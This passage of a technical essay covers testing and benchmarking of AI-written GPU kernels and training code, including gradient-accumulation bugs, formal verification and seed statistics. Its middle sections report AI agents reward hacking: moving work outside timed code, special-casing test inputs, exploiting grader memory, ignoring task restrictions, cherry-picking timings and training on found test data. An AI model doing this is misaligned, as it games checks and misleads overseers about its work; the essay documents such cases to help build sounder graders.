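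Exact tests can also work for some kernels that reorder arithmetic, if the inputs are chosen so that no rounding occurs. Suppose an engineer multiplies two matrices of whole numbers between −8 and 8, and each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products. No partial sum can exceed 262,144 in size, and 32-bit floating point represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. An ordinary matrix multiplication kernel that adds in 32 bits therefore never rounds, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. If even one bit is wrong, the kernel has a fault or is adding at lower precision than it should.

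### The gradient-accumulation fault

Gradient accumulation, which runs a batch in several parts to save memory, should change the result only through rounding. In October 2024, the makers of several widely used training libraries learned that their implementations were also computing something mathematically different.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains the fault in Transformers, the company's open-source library of language models. The code calculated the mean loss per token for each part of the batch, then averaged these means. It should have added up the loss over all the parts and divided by the total number of tokens, excluding padding, the filler added to short texts to match the length of longer ones.

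Suppose a batch has two parts:

| | Tokens | Mean loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Part 2 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Whole batch | 100 | 1.1 | 110 |

The true mean is 110 ÷ 100 = 1.1, but the mean of the two means is (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5. The uneven weighting of tokens is a bigger problem than the wrong reported loss. Each token in the short part contributes 1/20 of its loss to the result and each token in the long part contributes 1/180, when every token should contribute 1/100. A token in the short part therefore has nine times as much influence on the update as a token in the long part.

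If both parts had 50 tokens, the two methods would agree on 1.5. A test with texts of equal length would therefore pass, and someone writing a quick test is likely to choose equal lengths. Tests of single kernels would also pass, as would a finite-difference check, because the code computes the correct gradient of the wrong loss. A test can find the fault by using texts of different lengths and comparing the accumulated gradient with the gradient of the undivided batch.

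The fault went unfixed for years partly because a popular theory offered a plausible explanation for the mismatch: rounding errors built up as the code added the gradients. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), written by the developers of a library for adapting language models, reports that somebody first noticed the mismatch in 2021. Adding the gradients in 32 bits did not remove it. Unsloth then removed the division by the number of tokens, and the loss curves for every way of splitting the batch coincided, so the division must have caused the mismatch.

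Unsloth also measured the effect on the trained weights. It trained a small set of extra weights attached to an existing model, once with an undivided batch of 16 texts and then with the batch split in different ways. It calculated each split run's distance from the undivided run as the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights. Unsloth attributes a distance of 0.0068 to rounding, which provides a baseline for judging the faulty method's distances. Those ranged from 0.0196 to 0.0286 and grew with the number of parts.

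The faulty method can give a loss that is too low, although Unsloth claims to prove that the loss is always higher. Its proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, so that shorter texts have a higher loss per token. If the two losses in the example above change places, the true mean is 1.9 and the mean of the means is still 1.5. In Unsloth's experiments the loss was always higher, perhaps because the model has less context in a short text. An engineer looking for this fault elsewhere should watch for a gap in either direction.

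The loss curves of faulty and correct code can look very similar. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) describes how Hugging Face's team reproduced the fault on a language model with 135 million weights. One run used batches of eight texts, and the other split each batch into two parts of four. Their loss curves were close but not the same, and after the fix they agreed to about five decimal places.

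The same mistake can occur when several GPUs share a batch, because each GPU counts only its own tokens. To get the exact mean, the GPUs have to exchange their counts, which takes extra time. muellerzr found the results very close even without the exchange and leaves the choice to the user. Skipping the exchange saves time but slightly changes the weight updates, so the new code will probably fail a strict comparison.

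Hugging Face released its fix within a day or so, but the fault can still return. The company's current guide, *Gradient accumulation*, says that a custom loss function should accept the total number of prediction targets as an argument. If it doesn't, the software divides the loss by the number of parts, which brings back the old error when the function returns a mean. Loss calculations are a natural target for optimisation, so an agent could reintroduce the fault by writing a faster loss function.

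### The setting that did nothing

According to METR, compiled NanoGPT speedrun code ignored a setting called `window_size` for months until the agent system Station detected the problem. The window limits how far back in the text attention reaches, and shorter windows need less calculation. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists mixing short and long windows, and changing the window during training, among the contest's established techniques.

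METR doesn't explain the cause. A compiler can produce such a fault by reading a setting once, while it translates the program, and building the value into the translated code. If someone later changes the setting, the source code shows the new value but the program keeps using the old one.

Contributors could easily miss this because the program didn't crash and still reached the target loss, which is all the contest requires. Comparing each new record with the previous one would not have revealed the problem if both ignored the setting. A direct test is to change the setting and check that the output changes. The engineer can also compare the program's results with and without the compiler at two or more values of the setting, since the compiled program might happen to be right at a single value.

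If the compiled and uncompiled programs disagree, the next step is to find where. In *Debugging story*, a PyTorch user describes a model that produced garbage text after compilation. The user ran it with only the earlier stages of the compiler switched on and got correct results, so the fault had to be in the last stage, Inductor. PyTorch's tool for reducing a failing program to a minimal example broke on this model, so any of thousands of operations could still have been at fault.

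### Why the inputs have to vary

Both of these faults show up only with certain inputs or settings, and tests of AI-written kernels often try only a narrow range. According to *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), almost all of these tests try a few random inputs of one fixed shape and compare the outputs with a reference. The paper's stricter checker was run on a public collection of machine-generated kernels that had all passed their original tests, and it found that 39.5% had faults too serious to be explained by numerical tolerance.

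The checker also found a real defect in one of the paper's own hand-written kernels, which suggests that the errors it reports are not just a result of its strictness. However, the 39.5% figure comes from a single collection and may not hold for the output of newer models.

The shapes of test matrices matter because kernels process matrices in blocks. If a kernel uses blocks of 128 by 128, a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix divides into complete blocks. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the last block in each row extends past the edge. The kernel needs extra code to handle that block, and only a test on the second matrix runs that code.

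Some losses of precision show up only on large inputs. FP16, a common 16-bit format, can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but not 2,049. A kernel that keeps a running total in this format can add 1,000 ones correctly. If it adds 4,096 ones, the total stops at 2,048, because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. A test that uses only short sums would therefore miss an error that halves the result of a longer sum.

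Random test values tend to be moderate, so they can miss errors in how code handles extremes. Driscoll and colleagues give the example of an optimisation that leaves out a clipping step, which limits values to a fixed range. The output is still correct if every test value falls within that range. Random tests can also miss errors in softmax, a calculation inside attention that turns scores into proportions. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Careful code first subtracts the largest score from every score, which doesn't change the result mathematically. If an agent removes the subtraction, the kernel still works for ordinary random scores. But the exponential of a score of 100 is too large for 32-bit floating point, so the kernel divides infinity by infinity. Tests should therefore include very large values, zeros, infinities and invalid numbers.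 They should also repeat the same input several times to catch results that vary from run to run.

Testing a kernel in isolation may miss errors even with a good set of inputs. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied AI-written kernels for generating text with trained models, describes how a kernel can read past the end of its input and still pass because the next stretch of memory happens to be accessible in a small test program. Inside the full model, the same kernel can try to read memory it isn't allowed to access and crash. Their system therefore accepts a kernel only after testing it inside the model on the intended workload, a precaution that also makes sense for training.

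Real data also contains things that nobody thinks to put in a test. Liquid AI's *Designing Loops for Production-Grade Work* describes a late-2025 experiment in which the company asked two coding agents to write a tokenizer trainer, a program that builds a language model's vocabulary of tokens. Within 30 minutes, both produced a version that passed its own tests on a few megabytes of clean text. On the production data, the program ran out of memory after about 1% of the text. Other faults produced no error message. In one case, two outside libraries loaded the finished vocabulary and gave the same results for everything except numbers, which they split differently. The agents could not alter those libraries, which made them a better check than tests the agents had written. Claude Opus 4.5 eventually fixed all the known problems over several rounds, and nobody at the company read its code.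 The company is describing its own success and doesn't report how the program would have fared with a different outside check.

### What a proof adds

Code can pass every test an engineer runs and still fail on an untested input. *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization* (Wei, 2026) defines equivalence checking as determining whether two programs give identical outputs for all possible inputs. Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, which tries to do this for a GPU kernel and its reference implementation.

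Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers. For a softmax over two scores, *x* and *y*, the plain version gives

e<sup>*x*</sup> ÷ (e<sup>*x*</sup> + e<sup>*y*</sup>)

as its first output. The version that subtracts the larger score, *M*, gives

e<sup>*x* − *M*</sup> ÷ (e<sup>*x* − *M*</sup> + e<sup>*y* − *M*</sup>)

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second expression by e<sup>*M*</sup> turns it into the first. Volta has a procedure that decides whether such expressions are equal, and a match holds for every possible pair of scores. Volta took under three minutes to check the formulas from each kernel its developers tried, including matrix multiplication, convolution and attention.

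Volta also looks for data races, in which one thread writes to a piece of memory while another reads or writes it, and nothing determines which happens first. Tests are bad at finding these because the threads may run in a harmless order every time. Volta follows one order of execution and records which memory each thread uses between barriers, the points where threads wait for one another. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if Volta finds no race or deadlock in this order, every other order gives the same result.

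Volta's proofs require the number of threads, the size of every array and the outcome of every branch to be known in advance, so a proof for one array size doesn't cover another. Volta also can't handle optimisations that move work between separate blocks of threads, or some newer ways for threads to signal one another. If a kernel breaks these rules, Volta reports an error instead of giving a verdict.

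In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write the proofs. Human experts first use Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to define what each GPU instruction does. They do this once for each GPU programming language. Agents then break a kernel into segments and try to prove that each segment matches the corresponding part of a PyTorch program. Lean checks every step, so an agent's mistake causes the proof to fail instead of producing a false guarantee.

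One example is a language model's matrix multiplication kernel, about 300 lines long, with one barrier missing. Without it, one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. The kernel can pass every test on a GPU where the reads happen to finish first. LARK finds the race and identifies the two threads involved.

LARK verified 10 of 12 simple kernels with the language model GLM 5.3, and all five kernels in a harder group with Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang and colleagues then picked ten kernels at random from popular open-source programs for running language models. LARK verified nine and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth. This is useful evidence that the method works on real code, although the sample is small and the kernels were for running models rather than training them. A failed proof is less informative than a successful one, because the kernel may be correct even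 if the agent can't prove it.

Both tools treat numbers as exact. This lets them ignore harmless differences in the order of addition, but also hides real numerical faults. With exact numbers, the two versions of softmax are equal even when a score is 100, so a proof would still succeed if an agent removed the subtraction. Zhang and colleagues leave rounding to ordinary tests. LARK also assumes unlimited memory, so it can't guarantee that a kernel stays within the arrays it is given. A kernel that filled its output array correctly but also wrote past the end could still be verified, because LARK compares only the values inside that array with the PyTorch program's.

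*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) addresses the first of these gaps. Its system proves equivalence over floating-point values for a range of basic neural-network kernels, under explicitly stated assumptions. It found faults in AI-written kernels that had passed both conventional tests and checks based on exact arithmetic. Such proofs should be most useful for operations like softmax, where a change that is harmless in exact arithmetic can cause overflow in floating point.

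The three systems all check kernels, but much of what can go wrong in training code is outside the kernels. The gradient-accumulation fault, for example, was in how the code combined the losses from different parts of a batch. Even a proof that included that step could have missed the fault if it fixed the sizes at two parts of 50 tokens each, because the mean of the means then equals the overall mean.

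## How can a reported speed-up be false although the tests pass?

A reported speed-up is the old program's running time divided by the new one's, and it counts only if the new program passes its tests. The figure is false if the measured time leaves out some of the work, if the correctness test accepts code that doesn't do the work, or if the new code breaks a rule that the grader doesn't enforce.

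Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a good score in one of these ways. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because an optimising agent keeps any edit that lowers the measured time, whether or not the edit saves work. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that a model may also have learned such strategies during its own training, when automatic graders scored its code.

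### Work outside the timed part

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a false speed-up in a recurring test where models speed up a small language-model trainer. The model found a function that the program called outside the timed part and moved all the relevant computation into it, so the timed call only had to look up the result.

Suppose a program spends 1 second on untimed preparation and 60 seconds on timed training. If an AI moves all the training into the preparation function, the program still takes about 61 seconds, but the timed part might take only 0.006 seconds, a reported speed-up of 10,000×. The results are still correct, so comparing them with a reference implementation won't reveal the problem.

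Anthropic automatically checks the transcript of every trial (the record of what the agent wrote and ran) for cheating and technical problems. Anthropic had not seen this hack in the test before. It excluded every trial with "validation exceptions" from the final scores, and people reviewed all the highest-scoring trials. The published 52× should therefore be free of the hack, but it is an average, so a hack that the automatic check missed in a lower-scoring trial could still have raised it.

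On a GPU, a timer can miss work even when all of it starts inside the timed part. The CPU places kernels in a queue, called a stream, and carries on before the GPU has run them, so the timer must wait for the GPU to finish before it stops. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI-written kernels inside real AI software, explains that if the timer waits only for the default stream and the new code uses another, the timer records little more than the time needed to launch the kernel. By the time the correctness test reads the output, the GPU has finished and the output is right.

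Stored results cause a similar error. Timers usually run code many times and average the running times. If the input is always the same, the code can calculate the answer once and return a saved copy after that. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on Ascend AI processors, guards against this and against tampering with the timer.

To avoid all of these problems, the engineer can start the clock before the program starts, stop it only when the complete output is available, and use a new input for each repetition. For a training program, this means timing everything from launch until the final weights are on disk. The total then includes start-up and compilation, which happen only once per run. They matter little in a long training run but can hide a real improvement in a two-minute test, so the engineer should report their times separately instead of leaving them out.

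A complete measurement can still mislead if the agent chooses which timing to report. In another optimisation job, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted that the stable median was about 7.58.

### Tests that accept missing work

The best-studied examples of weak correctness tests come from KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark in which a model has to write faster GPU kernels for 250 PyTorch programs. The grader runs the PyTorch version and the new kernel on the same random input and compares the outputs.

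*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a bug in this procedure. The grader ran the PyTorch version first. When the new kernel allocated memory for its output, it was given the memory that still contained PyTorch's correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output therefore passed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's developers, reports that kernels that computed nothing also passed. A grader can prevent this by filling the output memory with invalid numbers before the new code runs.

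An absolute tolerance that is too large for the numbers involved has the same effect. KernelBench allows an absolute error of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found two AI-written kernels that passed without doing the required computation because the correct outputs were smaller than the tolerance. Nothing in the experiment had encouraged the model to take such shortcuts. An automatic check for cheating missed both kernels because it looked for forbidden library calls, and they made none.

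Other kernels work only on inputs like those in the test. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs lay between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. The kernel checked whether its input had the same shape as the test input and, if so, returned it unchanged. The measured speed-up was 374×. In a real network, where negative values are common, using this kernel would have had the same effect as removing ReLU.

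### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent system that writes kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported that the system's kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52×, but a few operations had speed-ups of 50× or more. In its announcement, the company cited speed-ups of 10 to 100×.

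On 24 February, a few days after the claim, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they avoided the correctness check. Sakana confirmed this in a statement that the technology site Hackster quotes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. It said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", as well as other exploits in the tasks. The company apologised to readers, said it had strengthened its grader and promised to revise the paper. The statement doesn't include details of the exploit, but reusing PyTorch's output memory would fit the description.

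Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report quotes the company's chief executive, David Ha, as saying that the system "cheated" and that preliminary results put the real gain closer to 10% to 100%. The summary describes the original claim as a hundredfold speed-up of training. But the paper covered only inference (running finished models), and the system did not compute gradients, so the results would not have shown that training could run faster even if every kernel had been valid.

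Sakana later built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speed-up of 3.13× for an agent system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks. The average fell to 1.49× without the tasks that had flaws, such as outputs close to zero or outputs that barely changed when the input did.

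That drop reflects more than cheating, because most of the removed tasks had PyTorch versions that an AI model had judged inefficient. One such task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The new kernel scaled each row and ran 51 times faster than the PyTorch version, which did not use this shortcut. The kernel's speed is real, but the speed-up reflects only how slow the starting code was.

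In another task, a softmax receives only one score, so the proportion it returns is always 1, and the final output is the same constant for every input. A kernel that hard-coded the 1 ran about 124 times faster than PyTorch. Its output is correct for every input, so no correctness test could reject it. The fault is in the task, which requires a long calculation whose result doesn't depend on the data.

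Robust-kbench tests each kernel with several input shapes and starting weights, measures time in more than one way, and includes some backward passes. On these tasks, the best forward-pass kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch, and the backward-pass gains were smaller. Kernels for two of the simpler operations lost speed on shapes the agents had not optimised for.

### Rules that the grader doesn't enforce

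Code can do all the required work inside the timed part and still have an invalid score. Anthropic used to give its kernel task in three variants, two of which restricted the optimisations that a model could make. Anthropic explains in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the software around the model repeatedly encouraged it to consider whether it could do more, which often led models to break the restrictions. The grader didn't reject the resulting code, so the scores were "spuriously high" and measured a mixture of programming skill and willingness to ignore instructions.

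Anthropic stopped treating the two restricted variants as reliable and kept the unrestricted one, where this fault can't occur because there is no rule to break. That works for a test of skill, but an engineer who needs the restriction can't drop it.

In training code, the most important restriction is often that the weight updates must stay the same apart from rounding. An agent might switch some multiplications to a lower precision and still pass a loose numerical test. The engineer would then have an optimisation that changes the training dynamics but appears to preserve them.

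The fix is to enforce each rule in software. If the code may use only one processor core, the grader can run it on a machine with one core. If it must keep 32-bit numbers, the grader can check each array's number format and switch off TF32, a reduced-precision mode on NVIDIA GPUs. Some rules, such as keeping "the same algorithm", are harder for a program to check, so a person has to read the code.

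### How common are invalid results?

The published rates differ widely, partly because they count different things. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) re-examined kernels from Sakana's original system. The language model o3-mini looked for flaws in a sample of the kernels and wrote new tests, which people then checked. These tests showed that KernelBench had overestimated the rate of correct kernels by 31%. Many of the faulty kernels may contain ordinary bugs, such as a wrong assumption about an input's memory layout.

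*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) checked for reward hacking by an agent working on 235 kernel problems from recent AI models, 46 of which are backward passes. The checks flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions. This figure covers all attempts, so it doesn't show how many of the best kernels were invalid. That share could be higher, because a hack can produce a very large speed-up and outrank valid kernels.

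*KernelBench-Verified* shows the effect on a headline score most clearly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each KernelBench task and kept the fastest kernel that passed. Under the standard rules, GPT-5.5 did best, with an average speed-up of 1.43×. With additional inputs and a fairer comparison, its average fell to 0.88×, slower than PyTorch, and no model averaged more than 1×. The models could not test and improve their kernels, so agents that can may score higher.

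The additional inputs exposed input-specific shortcuts in 11.6% of the problems, but most of the fall in average speed-up came from the fairer comparison. The standard benchmark runs PyTorch's matrix multiplications at full 32-bit precision, while a new kernel can use TF32 and still pass. When the researchers enabled TF32 for PyTorch too, GPT-5.5's average speed-up on tasks that combine several operations fell from 1.67× to 0.88×. The additional inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85×. They had a larger effect on single operations, lowering the average from 1.37× to 1.17× before the TF32 baseline reduced it to 0.90×.

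These rates all concern kernels. There is less evidence about whole training programs, but it points the same way. METR reported a high rate of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering tasks, especially by OpenAI's o3. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, the most hackable of these tasks is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model.

### What the repairs cost and what they miss

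*KernelBench-Verified* repeats the correctness test with the original inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and the negative numbers expose the false ReLU. These checks can reuse existing kernels and add only a few short runs for each. The inputs have to stay hidden, because an agent that knows them can write code for those cases too. Choosing a random seed after the agent has submitted its code makes it harder to tailor the code to the test.

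Some hacks still pass the hidden tests. Two AI judges both flagged 6 of the 453 fast kernels that had passed, and 4 of those were genuine. The hidden tests also don't vary input shapes, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues consider it legitimate to write a kernel for one shape. That seems reasonable for training code, where shapes often stay the same throughout a run, but anyone who later changes the batch size or text length should repeat the tests.

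Timing the whole program from a separate process prevents the code from interfering with the timer. *RealisticTritonBench* installs each kernel in the software that will use it, then measures speed and accuracy from processes that the kernel can't reach. But each trial takes longer, and ordinary variation between runs can hide the gain from a kernel that accounts for only a small share of the running time. *SOL-ExecBench* reduces this variation by fixing the GPU's clock speed and clearing its cache, a small, fast memory that may still hold data from the previous run. Correctness tests are still necessary because these timing methods don't check whether the program did the right work.

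The agent should also be unable to edit the tests and, if possible, unable to read the answers. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on it. Keeping such files on another machine prevents this, but it takes some extra engineering and gives the agent less feedback when its code fails. It wouldn't have prevented the hack in the trainer test, which moved the work without changing the timer.

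A grader may contain loopholes that its developers haven't noticed, so it makes sense to have an agent look for them before relying on the grader's scores. Lin and colleagues ran their agent on every candidate problem for *SOL-ExecBench* and removed those where it could exploit an ambiguity in the task. This takes computing time, and the agent finds only some of the loopholes and can miss others. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits appear even after developers fix the known ones, and are often harder to detect.

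One check doesn't depend on anticipating the exploit. Every operation needs a minimum amount of arithmetic and data transfer, and a GPU has a maximum speed for both. The Stanford researchers work this out for multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100:

- The multiplication needs 2 × 4,096<sup>3</sup>, or about 137 billion, operations. At 990 trillion operations per second, this takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
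- Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes at least 0.03 milliseconds.

A kernel cannot finish in less than the larger of the two times, 0.138 milliseconds. If it appears to, the measurement is wrong or the kernel has skipped some work.

The same arithmetic works for a whole training step. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per weight per token, counting the forward and backward passes. With a billion weights and a million tokens, that is 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, so eight H100s need at least 0.76 seconds at 16-bit precision.

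This check takes almost no effort, but it only catches impossible speeds. Real code usually runs much slower than the limit allows, so a program that skips a third of its work may still look plausible. The check can also reject a valid improvement if the engineer counts unnecessary operations. For the diagonal matrix, a minimum time calculated from the full multiplication would be far too long, and the fast kernel might appear to beat it.

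Reviewing transcripts can reveal problems that no measurement shows, such as an agent writing that it plans to move work out of the timed part. A transcript check covered every Mythos trial. Reading transcripts takes people a long time, so a language model usually does the first pass, but language models make mistakes. In *KernelBench-Verified*, two of the six kernels that both AI judges flagged were false alarms. In Sakana's experiments, an AI verifier that looked for numerical errors in code was right about 73% of the time on 30 kernels, half of them faulty, compared with 50% for guessing.

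An agent may also take a shortcut without leaving any sign of it in the transcript. The Stanford researchers therefore recommend inspecting any kernel that achieves a high score, even if it passes the automatic checks. This is slow, but an engineer has to read only the code that will go into the training run, not the hundreds of variants the agent discarded.

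## How is a change judged when it is meant to alter learning?

A dynamics-changing optimisation is meant to produce different weights, so the engineer has to check whether the new code reaches the same loss in less time. One run of each version isn't enough, because the final loss also depends on the seed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, runs of the same code with different seeds typically differ by a thousandth or two in final loss, and a real improvement can be just as small. The engineer therefore has to run both versions with several seeds and compare the averages, which still leaves some risk of being wrong.

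The old code's output is still useful for finding bugs before training starts. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students prepared a speedrun submission. They required every new architectural component to start switched off, usually by multiplying it by a factor that started at zero, and they required the new program's output to match the old one's bit for bit before the first update. Several of their first drafts had bugs, and without this rule they could not tell whether a difference in the starting loss came from the idea or from a mistake. A factor of zero also hides any mistake inside the new component, but an engineer can find such mistakes by switching the component on and comparing it with a slow, plain version.

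### The speedrun's rule

Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest repository's front page with records up to May 2025, gives three rules for a new record:

- Contestants may not change the streams of training and validation text, although they may change the batch size and the length of the texts.
- The mean validation loss must be 3.28 or less, and the contestant must supply enough runs to show this at p < 0.01.
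- Contestants may not add compiler settings. Some of these save a few seconds of timed training but make the untimed compilation last more than half an hour.

The *p*-value in the second rule is the probability of getting results at least this good if the true mean were exactly 3.28. A contestant who has only made the program run faster, "without touching the ML", doesn't have to supply this evidence. That exemption makes sense for optimisations that preserve behaviour, but it relies on somebody classifying the change correctly, which is hard when a kernel uses lower precision.

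The Yale submission shows how the test works in practice. In an attention layer, each token gathers information from other tokens and also from itself. The students added a component that removes some of the information a token gets from itself, since the model already has it, and let training decide how much to remove in each part of the layer. They ran three versions ten times each on eight H200 GPUs:

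| Version | Scheduled steps | Time | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.27941 | 0.00145 |
| Old record, shortened | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.28316 | 0.00093 |
| New component, shortened | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.27865 | 0.00105 |

Cutting 30 steps saves 1.64 seconds, but the old code then misses the target of a loss below 3.28. The new component brings the loss back below 3.28 and adds about 1.09 seconds of calculation, for a net saving of 0.55 seconds, or 0.7%. The program reaches the target sooner even though it runs fewer steps per second.

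To test the result against the rule, divide the distance from the target by the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs:

(3.28 − 3.27865) ÷ (0.00105 ÷ √10) ≈ 4.1

With ten runs, a value of 4.1 corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.0014, so the submission passes easily. djdumpling reports this *p*-value for the improvement in loss over the old record, but the published averages don't support that. A direct comparison of the two versions' losses gives a one-sided *p* of about 0.1. The new record doesn't depend on that comparison, because the contest requires only that the faster code still reach the target.

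The old record does worse on the same test. Its ten runs on this machine give *p* ≈ 0.1 against the target, so they would fail the contest's rule. Their mean is so close to 3.28 that passing would take about 35 runs. The best evidence that the new component helps learning is in the last two rows of the table, where both versions train for 1,410 steps and the gap between them is 0.0045, about ten times its standard error.

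### Two other ways to keep score

MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, compares how long different systems of hardware and software take to train a given model to a fixed quality. Because training times vary with the random seed, each entrant repeats the run a set number of times, drops the fastest and slowest results and averages the rest.

MLPerf's main division is meant to keep learning the same for everyone. Entrants must train the specified model and may adjust only certain settings. The organisers also publish how much training data the reference implementation needs at different batch sizes. If an entry reaches the target with significantly less data, the reviewers suspect that the entrant has changed the learning method as well as the speed. Entrants with more money could still benefit from searching longer for good settings, so the rules let entrants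 adopt one another's settings during the review.

AlgoPerf, also from MLCommons, compares training algorithms on fixed hardware and models. The score depends on how quickly an algorithm reaches set targets on several different tasks. Entrants can either submit a range for each setting, from which the organisers draw the same small number of combinations for everyone, or submit an algorithm that chooses its own settings during the timed run. Tuning counts as part of the method in both cases, so an optimiser that works well only after hundreds of trials will score badly.

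The speedrun does not limit tuning. A contestant can spend a year or $10,000 of computing on it, and only the final program's time counts. That suits a contest meant to find the fastest program, but it makes a speedrun record weak evidence that one optimiser is better than another in general.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf fixes the training time instead of the loss. According to Mintlify's *record submissions*, a copy of the contest's documentation, an entry must train in under ten minutes on eight H100s and reach a loss at least 0.005 nats below the current leader's. It also needs statistical evidence at p < 0.01. The minimum improvement keeps contestants from claiming records with gains too small to matter, but it also excludes small gains that are real.

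### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the engineer wants to detect. For a comparison of two averages, a standard approximation is

*n* = 2σ²(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)² ÷ δ²

Here *n* is the number of runs of each version, σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and δ is the true difference in loss. The value *z*<sub>1</sub> sets how often a useless change may pass, and *z*<sub>2</sub> sets how often the test should detect a real improvement of size δ, which statisticians call its power. If 1% of useless changes may pass, *z*<sub>1</sub> is 2.33. For 90% power, *z*<sub>2</sub> is 1.28. The sum is 3.61 and its square is about 13, so

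*n* ≈ 26 × (σ ÷ δ)²

In the Yale runs, removing 30 steps raised the old code's loss by 0.00375, or about 0.000125 per step. This gives a rough way to translate losses into steps. With σ = 0.0014, the students' figure for the variation between seeds, the formula gives:

| Difference in loss | Worth about | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0028 (two standard deviations) | 22 steps | 7 |
| 0.0014 (one standard deviation) | 11 steps | 26 |
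| 0.0007 (half a standard deviation) | 6 steps | 104 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula also assumes that the engineer already knows σ. An engineer who has to estimate σ from seven runs should add one or two more.

Eleven steps are less than 1% of this training run, so detecting even a 1% improvement takes dozens of runs. That is practical on the speedrun, where running two versions 26 times each takes about 70 minutes on one eight-GPU machine. If each run lasted a month, the same test would take more than four years.

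The students saved time by testing in two stages. Each idea first got one run, which eliminated about a third of them. One run is enough to reject a bad idea. For example, halving the width of one type of layer put the loss 0.04 above the target, or almost 30 standard deviations. Ideas that survived got eight runs, and the students treated effects smaller than about one standard deviation as undetectable. That threshold is optimistic according to the formula. With eight runs per version and a 1% error rate, a real improvement of one standard deviation would fail the test roughly two times in three, so some of the rejected ideas may have been good.

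A change can also make results vary more between runs. When the students trained on short texts first and longer ones later, the standard deviation rose from 0.0014 to 0.0023, although djdumpling says they may not have done enough runs to be sure. An engineer should therefore measure the variation separately for each version.

### Showing that faster code is not worse

Some dynamics-changing optimisations aren't meant to improve learning. Lower precision, for example, makes each step faster, and the engineer only hopes that the model will learn about as well as before. Running each version three times and finding no significant difference doesn't show that the new code is harmless. With σ = 0.0014, a penalty of 0.0025 is not significant at the 1% level in a test that small, yet making up for it would take about 20 extra steps. The fewer runs the engineer does, the more likely they are to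 miss a real penalty.

A non-inferiority test avoids this by making the new code prove itself. The engineer first chooses a margin, the largest penalty in loss that would be acceptable, and assumes that the new code is worse by at least that much. The code passes only if the runs rule this out. At a 1% error rate, the condition is

(new mean − old mean) + 2.33 × σ × √(2 ÷ *n*) < margin

Suppose a lower-precision kernel saves 1.64 seconds per speedrun attempt. In that time the run could take 30 more steps, which would lower the loss by 0.00375, so a loss increase of 0.00375 would cancel the whole gain. The engineer might choose half of that, about 0.0019, as the margin. If the new code's mean loss is 0.0003 worse over ten runs of each version, the left-hand side is 0.0003 + 0.0015 = 0.0018, and the code passes. With the same means from only three runs of each, it is 0.0003 + 0.0027 = 0.0030,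 and the code fails, so too little testing now counts against the new code instead of in its favour.

The sample-size formula works here too, with the margin in place of δ. If the two versions really are equally good, about 14 runs of each give a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 0.0019.

The margin becomes a problem when an agent makes many changes in a row. Twenty changes could each pass with a penalty just under 0.0019 and together add almost 0.04 to the loss, about as much as the narrower layers that the Yale students rejected after a single run. To prevent this, the engineer should compare every version with the original code, not the previous version. A fixed target like the speedrun's also prevents it.

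### The best of a hundred useless changes

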